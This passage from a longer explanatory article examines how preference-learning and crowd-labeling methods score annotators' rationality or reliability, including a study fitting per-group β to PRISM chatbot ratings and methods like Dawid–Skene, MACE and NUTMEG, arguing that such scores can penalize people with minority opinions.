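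Preference learners usually have no way to record this. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note that people commonly treat such comparisons as errors and discard them. They propose letting annotators mark a pair as equally good or as incomparable, and learning several rewards at once from the answers. This makes training harder. They proved that any model with suitable behavior lacks convexity, a mathematical property that guarantees a standard fitting procedure will find the best solution.

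### What extra information can settle

A system can measure people's error rates directly by asking them questions with known answers. Suppose the minority member and the careless person from the earlier example, who both received a β of 0.97, each answer 20 factual questions at their earlier error rates. The minority member has a 92% chance of getting at least 18 right, and the careless person has a 6% chance. The system could then give them different β values even though they agree with the majority equally often.

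This works only if the answers are beyond dispute, because an answer key that contains majority opinions would penalize the minority again. It also assumes that people are as careful about matters of taste as about facts, but someone who checks dates thoroughly may still choose hastily between two jokes.

A system can ask people the same question twice and compare each person's two answers, instead of comparing that person with the majority. But people also change their answers when their preferences are mild or the options are incomparable.

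Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of shoppers who quickly skip products they strongly dislike. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a decision. Evidence builds faster when the preference is stronger, and cautious people set a higher threshold. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that this model reduces to logit, economists' name for the Boltzmann-rational formula, if the analyst ignores response times.

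In the simplest version of the drift-diffusion model, β corresponds to the threshold and the reward gap to the speed at which evidence builds up. The careful person with a mild preference and the careless person with a strong one both picked A 73% of the time, but under this model the careful person would take 16 times as long to choose, on average.

How far response times can be trusted to reveal a person's preferences depends on the nature of the noise. *ResponseRank* (2025) summarizes the conclusions of the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021). Response times can help recover preferences between options the person has already compared. Predicting which option they prefer in a new pair requires symmetric noise, and predicting how often they will choose each option requires a stricter assumption.

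Response times also take almost no extra effort to collect, according to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025). But people may take in evidence slowly for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preferences, such as tiredness or reading in a second language. When annotators compare long chatbot answers, much of the measured time is reading time. A system that treats slow answers as signs of weak preferences could therefore put slow readers at a new disadvantage.

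Reward and error can both be measured in money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who pays households to change when they use electricity and learns their costs from pairwise choices. In the model, a household's choice depends on the payment minus the inconvenience. If the planner varied the payments and found that each extra euro raised the log-odds of accepting by 0.5, the household's β would be 0.5 per euro. Landolt and colleagues instead keep payments equal across the options during learning and assume each household's β is already known.

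But a euro matters more to some people than to others. Hess and Train show that measuring utility in money makes the size of a person's errors inversely proportional to their sensitivity to price. Suppose two travelers care equally about a shorter trip and choose with equal care, but an extra euro matters five times as much to the poorer one. Measured in euros, the poorer traveler's β is five times as high, and the shorter trip appears to be worth only a fifth as much to them. A system that adds up rewards in euros would give the richer traveler's wish for a shorter trip five times as much weight as the poorer traveler's.

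## Have preference learners assigned lower rationality to some groups?

At least one preference learner has assigned lower rationality to some groups. In their December 2025 paper on reward uncertainty, Liu and colleagues fitted one reward to the choices of people from many countries, along with a formula that estimates each person's β from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. The formula gave higher values to people in the United States and people aged 55 to 64, and lower values to people whose religion or education fell under "other". Liu and colleagues interpret these as differences in rationality, but their method cannot separate careless choices from unusual ones, and some of the differences are too small or uncertain to rely on.

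### A dataset designed to capture disagreement

The choices come from PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people in late 2023 through Prolific, a crowdworking website. The participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and most were white. They all filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, and 1,396 of them then talked with chatbots.

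Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the participant, and two about something that people in their community or country disagreed about. At the start of each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 language models answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see.

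Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because the researchers wanted to record differences of opinion. They found many differences, even among some participants who happened to open with nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?" Chatbot rankings also varied by region. For example, mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving the top rating in an opening turn.

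### How the fit turns agreement into rationality

Liu and colleagues used only the first turn of each conversation. Four rated answers make six pairs, and in each pair they treated the higher-rated answer as the one the person chose. This produced 42,306 comparisons, or about 30 per person.

Their model is the Boltzmann-rational model with a β that depends on who is choosing:

β = fixed term + sum of the coefficients for the person's characteristics

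The characteristics are gender, age, education, employment, marital status, English fluency, religion, location, ethnicity, familiarity with language models and direct use of them. The researchers turned these into 38 features, mostly yes-or-no categories such as "age 55–64". The reward is the same for everyone. OPT-1.3B, a small language model that Meta released in 2022, represents a question and its answer as 2,048 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers.

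Because β multiplies the reward, adjusting both at once is a hard optimization problem with no guarantee of a single best solution. If either part stays fixed, though, fitting the other is straightforward. The algorithm therefore alternates between two small steps:

1. It holds the β coefficients fixed and adjusts the reward so that the recorded choices become more probable. Each choice moves the reward in proportion to the chooser's current β.
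2. It holds the reward fixed and adjusts the coefficients. A group's coefficient rises when its members choose the answer with the higher reward, and falls when they choose the other one.

Suppose the current reward for answer A is 2 higher than for answer B, and a group's β is 1. The model predicts that members will choose A 88% of the time. Each choice of A raises the group's β slightly, and each choice of B lowers it by about seven times as much, so β stays the same only if the group chooses A 88% of the time. If the group chooses A less often, its β falls, and its choices have less effect on the reward in the next round.

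Neither step checks whether people would give the same answer again. The procedure measures a group's rationality by how closely its choices agree with a reward learned from everybody. Liu and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the true values if it starts close enough to them and the data follow the model. In simulations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. But they generated the simulated data from the model, with one reward for everyone, so the simulations don't show what happens when people want different things.

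### The published coefficients

Liu and colleagues published 12 of the coefficients, each an estimated difference in β from a baseline group. The last column of the table is an illustration. It assumes a base β of 1 and uses the rule that the information in a choice is proportional to β squared when two answers are nearly equal in reward.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Confidence interval | Information per choice (base = 1) |
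|---|---|---|---|
| Age 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 | 1.65 |
| Age 45–54 | +0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 | 1.57 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 | 1.45 |
| Age 35–44 | +0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 | 1.41 |
| Location: US | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 | 1.34 |
| Never married | +0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 | 1.28 |
| Male | +0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 | 1.11 |
| Employed full-time | +0.024 | 0.019 to 0.030 | 1.05 |
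| English: fluent | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 1.02 |
| Religion: other | −0.035 | −0.048 to −0.023 | 0.93 |
| Education: other | −0.050 | −0.060 to −0.041 | 0.90 |
| Unsure about direct use of language models | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 | 0.85 |

Most of these differences are modest, but the model adds them up. With a base of 1, an American man aged 55 to 64 who is somewhat familiar with language models would have a β of 1.70. Someone who listed both their religion and education as "other" and was unsure whether they had used a language model would have a β of 0.84. When two answers seem equally good, one choice by the first person would affect the reward twice as strongly as one by the second and carry four times as much information.

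Liu and colleagues interpret a positive coefficient as higher rationality than the baseline group's and a negative one as lower. In their view, the fluency result indicates that better English makes preference judgments more reliable. They also note that people somewhat familiar with language models scored much higher, and they conclude that training a reliable reward model requires accounting for such differences.

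### Other explanations for the differences

As the previous section explained, a model with a shared reward gives a lower β to people who consistently want something unusual. This is likely in PRISM, because two thirds of its conversations were meant to be about values or controversies. Participants from the United States were the largest national group. If they have some tastes in common, the shared reward will reflect those tastes more than other groups', and their choices will agree with it more often. This would explain the positive coefficient for the United States.

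The age coefficients are harder to explain in this way, because people aged 55 to 64 made up only 13% of participants, while people aged 25 to 34 made up 30%. Older participants may have read the answers more carefully, and they may also have asked about different topics. Kirk and colleagues found that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did.

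These differences in topic matter because participants wrote their own questions. Suppose the reward model captures the full gap between two answers about travel but only half the gap between two answers about abortion. A person who is equally consistent on both topics would then appear to have twice the β when talking about travel. To simplify one of their theoretical conditions, Liu and colleagues assume that annotators' characteristics are independent of the questions and answers, but in PRISM they are related. This relationship would not bias the coefficients if the shared reward were correct, but a reward that works better on some topics than others would produce higher β estimates for the groups that choose those topics.

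The small base model makes that more likely. A weighted sum of OPT-1.3B's internal numbers can reward only the qualities that those numbers represent well, so a preference based on anything else looks like noise. Liu and colleagues give an example of two chatbots' reviews of science fiction films. One review, of *Tenet*, was broadly accurate. The other, of *Alita: Battle Angel*, praised Will Smith, who is not in the film, for playing a character named James Cameron, which is the name of the film's producer. The reviews received rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, respectively. With a β of 1, the model predicts that people will choose the accurate review 50.5% of the time, so always choosing accurate reviews over ones like this would barely raise an annotator's estimated rationality.

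Larger models predict people's choices only slightly better. *PEBS*, the paper on rating scales, trained reward models on PRISM. The one built from a language model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people who were not in its training data, about three percentage points more than the one built from a model with 0.5 billion. Guessing would get 50% right, so a shared reward leaves much of what PRISM participants chose unexplained, and the unexplained part includes their tastes as well as their mistakes.

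Converting ratings to choices adds another source of apparent error. If a participant likes two answers equally and leaves the sliders at 70 and 71, the conversion records a preference for the second. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked the chatbots, but Liu and colleagues describe no such threshold. A group whose members often rate two answers similarly could therefore receive a low β because they found the answers equally good.

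A simpler problem with Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the fluency result is that they don't identify the group with which they compare fluent speakers. PRISM's survey has separate categories for native speakers (886 people) and fluent speakers (405 people), so "fluent" probably mostly means people who speak English as a second language. If the comparison group is native speakers, the coefficient of +0.009 means that people with slightly weaker English scored slightly higher, which is the opposite of their interpretation. If it is people with basic English, the group has only seven participants.

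### How certain are the estimates?

The confidence intervals assume that all 42,306 comparisons are independent, but about 30 come from each person and as many as six come from the same four ratings. A person's carelessness or unusual taste affects all of their comparisons. For a trait such as gender, which is the same in all of a person's comparisons, the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons. Kirk and colleagues allowed for this in their own analysis of conversation topics by grouping errors by person.

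By a standard approximation, if the errors in one person's 30 comparisons have a correlation of 0.1, the intervals should be about twice as wide. The fluency coefficient would then be indistinguishable from zero.

The intervals appear too narrow for another reason. Under the model, if β is 1, a comparison is most informative about β when the reward gap is about 2.4. Even if every comparison had that gap, Liu and colleagues' formula would give an interval for men of at least ±0.02. The published interval is only ±0.0035. Either typical β values are far below 1, at around 0.17, or the published intervals contain an error.

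With a base β of 1 and more ordinary reward gaps of 1, the interval for men would be about ±0.03, or ±0.06 after doubling it to account for repeated answers. The coefficient for men, 0.053, would then be compatible with no difference. The same calculation gives about ±0.09 for the United States and ±0.12 for ages 55 to 64, so those coefficients would remain clearly above zero. The small negative coefficients for "other" religion and education would also be compatible with no difference, since these groups are probably much smaller.

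The base level itself is uncertain. Rewards can take any scale, so the researchers fixed one by setting the coefficient of the first feature to exactly 1, but they do not name that feature. If it is a constant that applies to everyone, a person in every baseline group has a β of 1, as in the illustration. If it is a category, such as one age group, a person outside it who is in every baseline group has a β of 0, which means random choice.

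This affects how large the differences are. The two people in the earlier example differ in β by a factor of 3.6 with a base of 0.5, 2.0 with a base of 1, and 1.5 with a base of 2. It could also affect the direction of the differences. Fixing a category's coefficient at 1 assumes that its members are more rational than the baseline group. If they are less rational, the best fit reverses the sign of every reward and of every other coefficient.

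*PEBS* provides a partial check. For each of 1,394 PRISM participants, it estimated a slope, which is how much the person's rating rises when the reward model's score rises by one unit. It then tested whether six characteristics, including age, gender, region, education and English fluency, were related to the slopes. None of the six was, after correction for multiple tests. Gender was related only to how generous people's ratings were overall, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in generosity.

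Two groups can have equal slopes but different βs if one gives more erratic ratings, and a test on 1,394 people could also miss small differences. But a group that disagreed with the shared reward should have lower slopes as well as a lower β. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that the large age and US coefficients reflect different preferences. They may reflect how erratically people rate, or the particular reward model. *PEBS* also attributes most of the variation in slopes between individuals to differences in values rather than noise in their ratings, which is a reason not to treat a person's low score as a sign of carelessness.

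### What the study leaves out

The 12 published rows are a selection, and all their intervals exclude zero. They include no coefficient for any ethnic group, although ethnicity was an input. They also include none for women, non-binary people, people over 65, native English speakers, members of any named religion or people from any region except the United States. Readers therefore cannot tell which groups received the lowest β, or whether the published differences are typical.

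The two "other" categories are also hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues warn that such categories have little real-world meaning, and give the example of an "other" ethnicity that combines Indigenous people with Middle Eastern and Arab people. Only 21 PRISM participants are Buddhist, Hindu or Sikh, so an analyst might well combine these groups. Kirk and colleagues list no "other" education level, so Liu and colleagues presumably merged some of the levels.

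The study also does not show that any group was disadvantaged. Liu and colleagues do not report whether letting β vary predicted PRISM choices better than giving everyone the same β, or whether it changed how well the reward fitted each group's preferences. They mainly studied how certain a learned reward is. They used the reward to compare two chatbots and to pick the best of up to 128 candidate answers, and used another reward model to grade the picks. No chatbot trained on this reward was released to the public, so the study is evidence that such a formula can rank groups by rationality, but not that the ranking has harmed anyone.

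### Adjusting β for each person, question or answer

Other researchers estimate reliability without using demographic characteristics. This approach dates back to at least 2013, with Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from crowdworkers' comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues explain that Crowd-BT estimates the probability that each worker reports the correct preference, and can detect workers who systematically report the opposite. A 2020 method replaced that probability with a coefficient for each worker that works like β and can be negative.

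*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It assumes that each pair of answers has a true preference, which may be a tie. For each annotator, it estimates a three-by-three table of the probability of each label given each true preference. Starting from the conflicting labels, it alternates between estimating the true preferences and the tables until they settle. It then gives the more reliable judgments more weight in training the language model. Since the annotators' labels are the only evidence of the true preferences, annotators are rated reliable when they agree with others who seem reliable.

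*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes comparing each annotator's answers with their other answers. Its reliability score combines several measures of consistency, such as whether an annotator gives the same answer at a later time or when the question is framed differently. The score multiplies the annotator's contribution to the training objective, so a person with unusual but stable views would keep full weight. However, one suggested version uses the lowest of the consistency measures, so someone who did badly on one of them would count for less however well they did on the rest.

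A person's reliability may also depend on the question. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues criticize using one β per annotator because someone may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. Two of the survey's three authors also co-wrote the December 2025 paper that fitted β to PRISM participants' characteristics. But the survey calls differences between PRISM users "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance", which fits poorly with a model that treats them as unequal rationality.

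Some methods set β from the difficulty of the question. Horter and colleagues describe work from 2024 that estimates difficulty from clicks, the time an annotator spends or a model's prediction. They object that this lowers the weight of every answer to a difficult question, including the good ones. Their own method, which the first section introduced, sets β according to the answer that the annotator chose:

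β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the level at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. If the language model estimates the probability of bias at 20% for people who choose A and 80% for people who choose B, β is 0.95 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. About 20 people choosing B would then have as much influence as one person choosing A.

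In the larger experiment, the original language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After training on labels that favored the biased answer three to one, it chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β and only 1.8% of the time with β fixed at 1. The benefit depended on how well the judge, the language model that estimates D, identified the biased answer. For 21 types of bias, the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and training with the adjusted β beat training with a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which the judge did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point.

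For some types of bias, the judge also tended to label the wrong answer as biased. Horter and colleagues corrected this by checking the judge against 20 examples of each type with known answers and reversing its scores where necessary. This check isn't possible for questions of taste or politics, which have no known answers. They found that their method tolerated random errors by the judge, but a judge that regularly mistook one group's views for bias would be making a systematic error.

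These experiments used no human annotators, so they do not show whether the method would lower any group's β. Horter and colleagues acknowledge "the risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They defend the practice only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years, and they left examples of stereotyping out of their data because they regard it as a social bias. Even so, a method that sets β by the chosen answer, unlike the other methods, can give two equally careful people different weights on the same question just because they answered differently.

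### Use outside research

It is not known whether any laboratory or product gives annotators or groups their own β. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Horter and colleagues name a company that does, and Horter and colleagues describe a fixed β as the usual practice. This is weak evidence that nobody uses separate values, because AI companies publish few details of how they process human feedback.

There is better evidence of a cruder practice, which is to give some people's choices full weight and others' none without estimating β. OpenAI did this when it screened people for InstructGPT and favored those who agreed with its researchers.

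## What happens to minority opinions when annotators are scored for reliability?

Most reliability scores rise when an annotator agrees with other annotators, so people with minority opinions tend to score badly even if they work carefully. Researchers have used such scores for decades in crowd labeling, where many people, often paid online workers, label the same items and nobody has an answer key. Crowd labeling offers better evidence than research on β because, in a few datasets, researchers used other information to identify the careless annotators and can therefore check whom a score removes.

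### Scoring people without an answer key

The standard approach comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate individual error rates in patient records when the patient's true answer was unknown. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, still documents a software version of their method. It works as follows:

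1. Guess each item's true label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and build an error table for each annotator that shows how often they gave each label when the true label was, say, "abusive".
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each item. Annotators with fewer apparent errors now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

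Suppose annotators label posts as abusive or acceptable, and the consensus follows the majority's view on almost every post. As in the earlier example about β, everyone follows their own view 95% of the time, and a minority member holds the opposite view on a quarter of the posts. This person matches the consensus 72.5% of the time. In the simplest version of the method, where errors are equally common for both labels, the weight of a person's vote is

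weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the share of the person's labels that match the consensus. The weight is 2.94 for a majority member and 0.97 for the minority member. These are the same values as the βs in the earlier example, where every reward gap was 1.

Suppose two majority members and three minority members label a disputed post. The initial vote gives the post the minority's label, three to two. After the reweighting, the two majority members outweigh the three minority members, and would outweigh even six.

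MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a popular alternative that makes a stronger assumption. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) proposed a model in which an annotator either tries or spams on each item. Annotators who try always give the true label, while those who spam follow a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always choosing the first label. An annotator's competence is the probability that they try.

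Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people who try still make mistakes, but they wanted a model simple enough to fit without an answer key. In MACE, anyone who tries gives the one true label, so the model can't represent honest disagreement. If the two labels are equally common, the minority member's 72.5% match rate is the rate MACE predicts for someone who tries on 45% of posts and guesses on the rest.

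| Annotator | Match with consensus | Dawid–Skene weight | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member, 5% errors | 95% | 2.94 | 0.90 |
| Majority member, 27.5% errors | 72.5% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Minority member who disagrees on 25% of posts, 5% errors | 72.5% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Person who answers at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Minority member who disagrees on 60% of posts, 5% errors | 41% | −0.36 | 0 |

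These scores work well on questions with correct answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that experts had already answered, such as deciding which of two events happened first. The competence scores correlated at about 0.9 with annotators' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other annotators.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labeling tasks on a scale from those such as counting the words in a document, where disagreement means somebody made a mistake, to those such as identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own experiences and beliefs. They add that answers to subjective questions also contain ordinary mistakes, so keeping every answer isn't a complete solution.

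### How crowd-labeling scores differ from β

These scores and β both rest on the assumption that there is one right answer for everybody, either a true label or a shared reward. Shejole and colleagues limit β to between −1 and 1 and describe it in crowd-labeling terms, calling a worker at 0 a "spammer" and a worker at −1 "adversarial".

Reliability scores differ in how much they penalize disagreement on close calls, where the options have similar rewards. In the Boltzmann-rational model, such a disagreement lowers an annotator's estimated rationality, β, only slightly. Dawid and Skene's method and MACE don't take an item's difficulty into account, so a minority that differs from the majority mainly on close calls would lose more influence under these methods than under β.

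Dawid and Skene's tables can also show the direction of a person's disagreements. Suppose an annotator with a low tolerance for abuse marks as abusive 95% of the posts whose consensus label is abusive, but also 25% of those whose consensus label is acceptable. When she labels a post acceptable, her vote has a weight of ln(0.75/0.05), or 2.71, which is close to a typical majority member's 2.94. When she labels a post abusive, the weight is only ln(0.95/0.25), or 1.34, which is less than half the majority member's, so she loses influence mainly when she objects to a post.

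Groups of annotators differ in how often they rate comments as toxic. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels for Wikipedia comments. Women rated 16.4% of comments as toxic and men 12.1%. Native English speakers rated 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%.

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues called these differences "group bias" and tried to correct for them to recover a single true label. Their model first estimates each annotator's error rates by adding up effects for gender, age, education and first language. The formula for β in the 2025 study of PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, has the same structure. Such a starting estimate helps when an annotator has labeled only a few items, but it also means that the person's demographic group affects how much their labels count before they have given much evidence of their own reliability.

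### Whom do the scores remove?

Researchers often remove the annotators with the lowest scores instead of giving them less weight. Hovy and colleagues warned against using agreement to decide whom to remove. Removing the person who disagrees most always raises the average agreement, even if that person's work is good, so researchers could keep removing people "until we have only one annotator with perfect agreement left".

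To find out whether a score removes careless annotators or dissenters, researchers need data in which the careless annotators have been identified some other way. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable. Most public datasets leave out the spammers' answers, and researchers who had removed spammers had often lost those answers by the time Fleisig and colleagues asked for them.

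In the first dataset, DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the second, 207 workers on the crowdworking website Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) answered 16 survey questions about their experiences of crowd work on a seven-point scale. The researchers identified 40 of the workers as spammers. Both teams used several kinds of evidence, including attention checks.

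Fleisig and colleagues tested three scores: MACE competence, each person's average Cohen's kappa, and a score from CrowdTruth, a framework from 2014. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, corrected for chance. CrowdTruth multiplies a person's agreement with other annotators by their agreement with the combined label for each item, and it penalizes disagreement less when an item is ambiguous. For each score, the researchers removed more and more of the lowest-ranked annotators and checked how many of those removed were spammers.

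A researcher who assumes that nobody is a spammer is right about 85% of the people in DICES-350 and 81% of those in the survey. Removing people improves on this baseline only if more than half of those removed are spammers. On the survey, no score achieved that at any cutoff, so at least half of the people each score removed were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at about 2% to 4%, or three to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline, even though it allows for ambiguity.

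Removing annotators also narrowed the range of opinions left in the data, and CrowdTruth narrowed it the most. As more annotators were removed, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues found that removing under 5% of annotators worked best. That would be at most 6 people in DICES-350, which had 19 spammers, and 10 in the survey, which had 40, so most of the spammers would stay in the data.

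Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, so the scores could not distinguish them from other annotators. The spammers who stood out gave almost the same answer every time, which made them less random than genuine annotators. MACE models such habits, but kappa and CrowdTruth measure agreement, which is better at detecting people who answer at random.

Fleisig and colleagues tested three reliability scores, kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE, on simulated spammers. All three were good at finding spammers who answered at random. But when the spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both DICES-350 and the survey. MACE found all of these spammers in DICES-350, but on the survey it did worse than removing no annotators.

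If the consensus is that 70% of a set of posts are acceptable, someone who marks every post acceptable without reading it matches the consensus 70% of the time. An honest annotator who disagrees with the consensus on 30% of the posts, and follows their own view 95% of the time, matches it 68% of the time, so a filter based on simple agreement would remove the honest annotator first.

The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the teams that identified the spammers may have misjudged some of them. Fleisig and colleagues also measured the loss of varied opinions without examining which demographic groups lost members. Their results show that using these scores removes genuine dissenters, but not whether it removes more people from one group than from another.

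### Giving each group its own true label

One way to protect minority opinions is to stop assuming that everyone shares a single true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE so that each item has a separate true label for each group. In this model, an annotator who is trying gives their own group's label, so disagreeing with other groups does not lower their estimated competence.

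Ivey and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. The annotators labeled 500 items, with five labels per item. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed, from none to all, and the average rate of random answers, from 0% to 25%.

As disagreement increased, older methods such as majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE still recovered the majority's labels but recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's. The minority's small size explains much of this. When five people label each item and 20% of annotators belong to the minority, minority members outnumber majority members on only about 6% of items, and about a third of items have no minority annotator.

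NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels much more reliably, although it remained less accurate for the minority. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels, but when it made up 10%, the method needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well.

NUTMEG's competence scores also tracked the simulated annotators' true competence more closely than MACE's did, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.58. Ivey and colleagues report that these correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority members. MACE could still treat the two groups unequally, because a correlation shows only how well the scores track differences between people within a group. For example, if three minority members with true competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 receive scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is perfect even though every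 score is too low.

Ivey and colleagues warn that older methods can make good annotators with different opinions look like poor ones. The correlations don't test this, because they don't measure how high the scores are. A direct test would compare the average gap between estimated and true competence in each group.

The benefits were less consistent with real annotators. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to each group's ratings than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the original labels. For offensiveness, no approach was significantly better than the others. NUTMEG also requires data on which group each annotator belongs to, and it still treats people who disagree with their group as spammers.

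*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for demographic information by grouping annotators who tend to agree with each other. It reports better results on 40 datasets in 18 languages than majority voting or a separate model for each annotator. However, it judges the results against majority-vote labels, so the improvement does not show that the method represents minority opinions better.

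In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) measured how poorly majority labels represent dissenters. In three datasets, on offensive language, irony and toxicity, they identified the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority. A model trained on majority labels predicted this group's answers less accurately than everyone else's, with gaps of 0.14, 0.14 and 0.20. Their method, AART, which learns a representation of each annotator, reduced the gaps to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.05.

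Some gap was inevitable, because a model that predicts the majority's answer will do badly for people selected because they disagree with the majority. Mokhberian and colleagues also say that their method does not separate careless answers from real disagreement, so some of the people whose answers it represents more accurately may have had no considered view.

### The case for filtering inconsistent answers

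Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this last possibility deserves more attention. They draw on a long tradition of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. If chatbot ratings contain many answers like these, protecting every unusual answer would preserve a lot of noise.

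Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI model to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0.

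To examine the effect on training data, Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms annotator for inconsistency and compared the more consistent half with the whole group. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. Their appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so the 17 reversals from filtering come to 11%. The 18.6% figure probably adds the two counts together.

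The annotators who were filtered out, the less consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, so a system trained on the remaining ratings would treat more prompts as harmful. In an analysis of 97 annotators, no demographic trait had a statistically significant effect on consistency scores at the 5% level, including gender, race, age, education and political views. The closest was a slight tendency for women to be rated as less consistent. An analysis of this size could miss small differences, but it suggests that the filter selects people by opinion much more than by demographic group.

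Ghafouri and colleagues see the link with permissiveness as evidence that inconsistency biases the data. But their score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, not whether the person changes their mind. It divides this variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a low score means that the person rates prompts on the same theme alike.

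Scoring annotators for reliability could penalize people for making careful distinctions. Suppose one annotator considers any prompt about self-harm dangerous and rates all of them around 90. Another gives a 10 to a parent who asks about warning signs and a 90 to someone who asks about methods. The second annotator will tend to look less consistent, even if both would give the same ratings a month later. Their average rating is also lower, so the link between inconsistency and permissiveness could arise even if everyone's opinions were stable.

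Asking people the same question twice would avoid this problem, but it would miss the spammers whom Fleisig and colleagues found easiest to recognize, because someone who gives the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency also can't show whether groups understand a question differently, which psychologists call a failure of measurement invariance. They also didn't test whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency improves reward models.

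### Selecting annotators who agree with staff

AI companies can also select for agreement before annotators label any training data. When OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT, it favored people who agreed with its researchers. The opinions of a small staff, rather than the crowd's consensus, therefore determined who counted as reliable.

Such a test can exclude many careful people. Suppose applicants must match the staff's answers on at least 16 of 20 questions, and the staff share the majority's views. An applicant who shares those views and makes errors 5% of the time will almost certainly pass. An equally careful applicant who disagrees with the staff on a quarter of questions has about a 32% chance of passing. If people like the second applicant make up 20% of those who apply, they will make up only about 7% of those who pass.

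The pass mark in this example is invented. The effect can occur without anyone intending it, since a company may want only to exclude people who don't read the answers. It could exclude them with less harm to minorities by using test questions whose answers are beyond dispute, which Fleisig and colleagues suggest as a way to identify spammers.

Developers may select for agreement again after collecting the data. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers often discard questions on which annotators disagree, or give those questions less weight. So even if an annotator with minority views passes the screening, they may have little influence on the questions where they disagree with the majority.

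## Do groups of people really differ in how consistently they choose?

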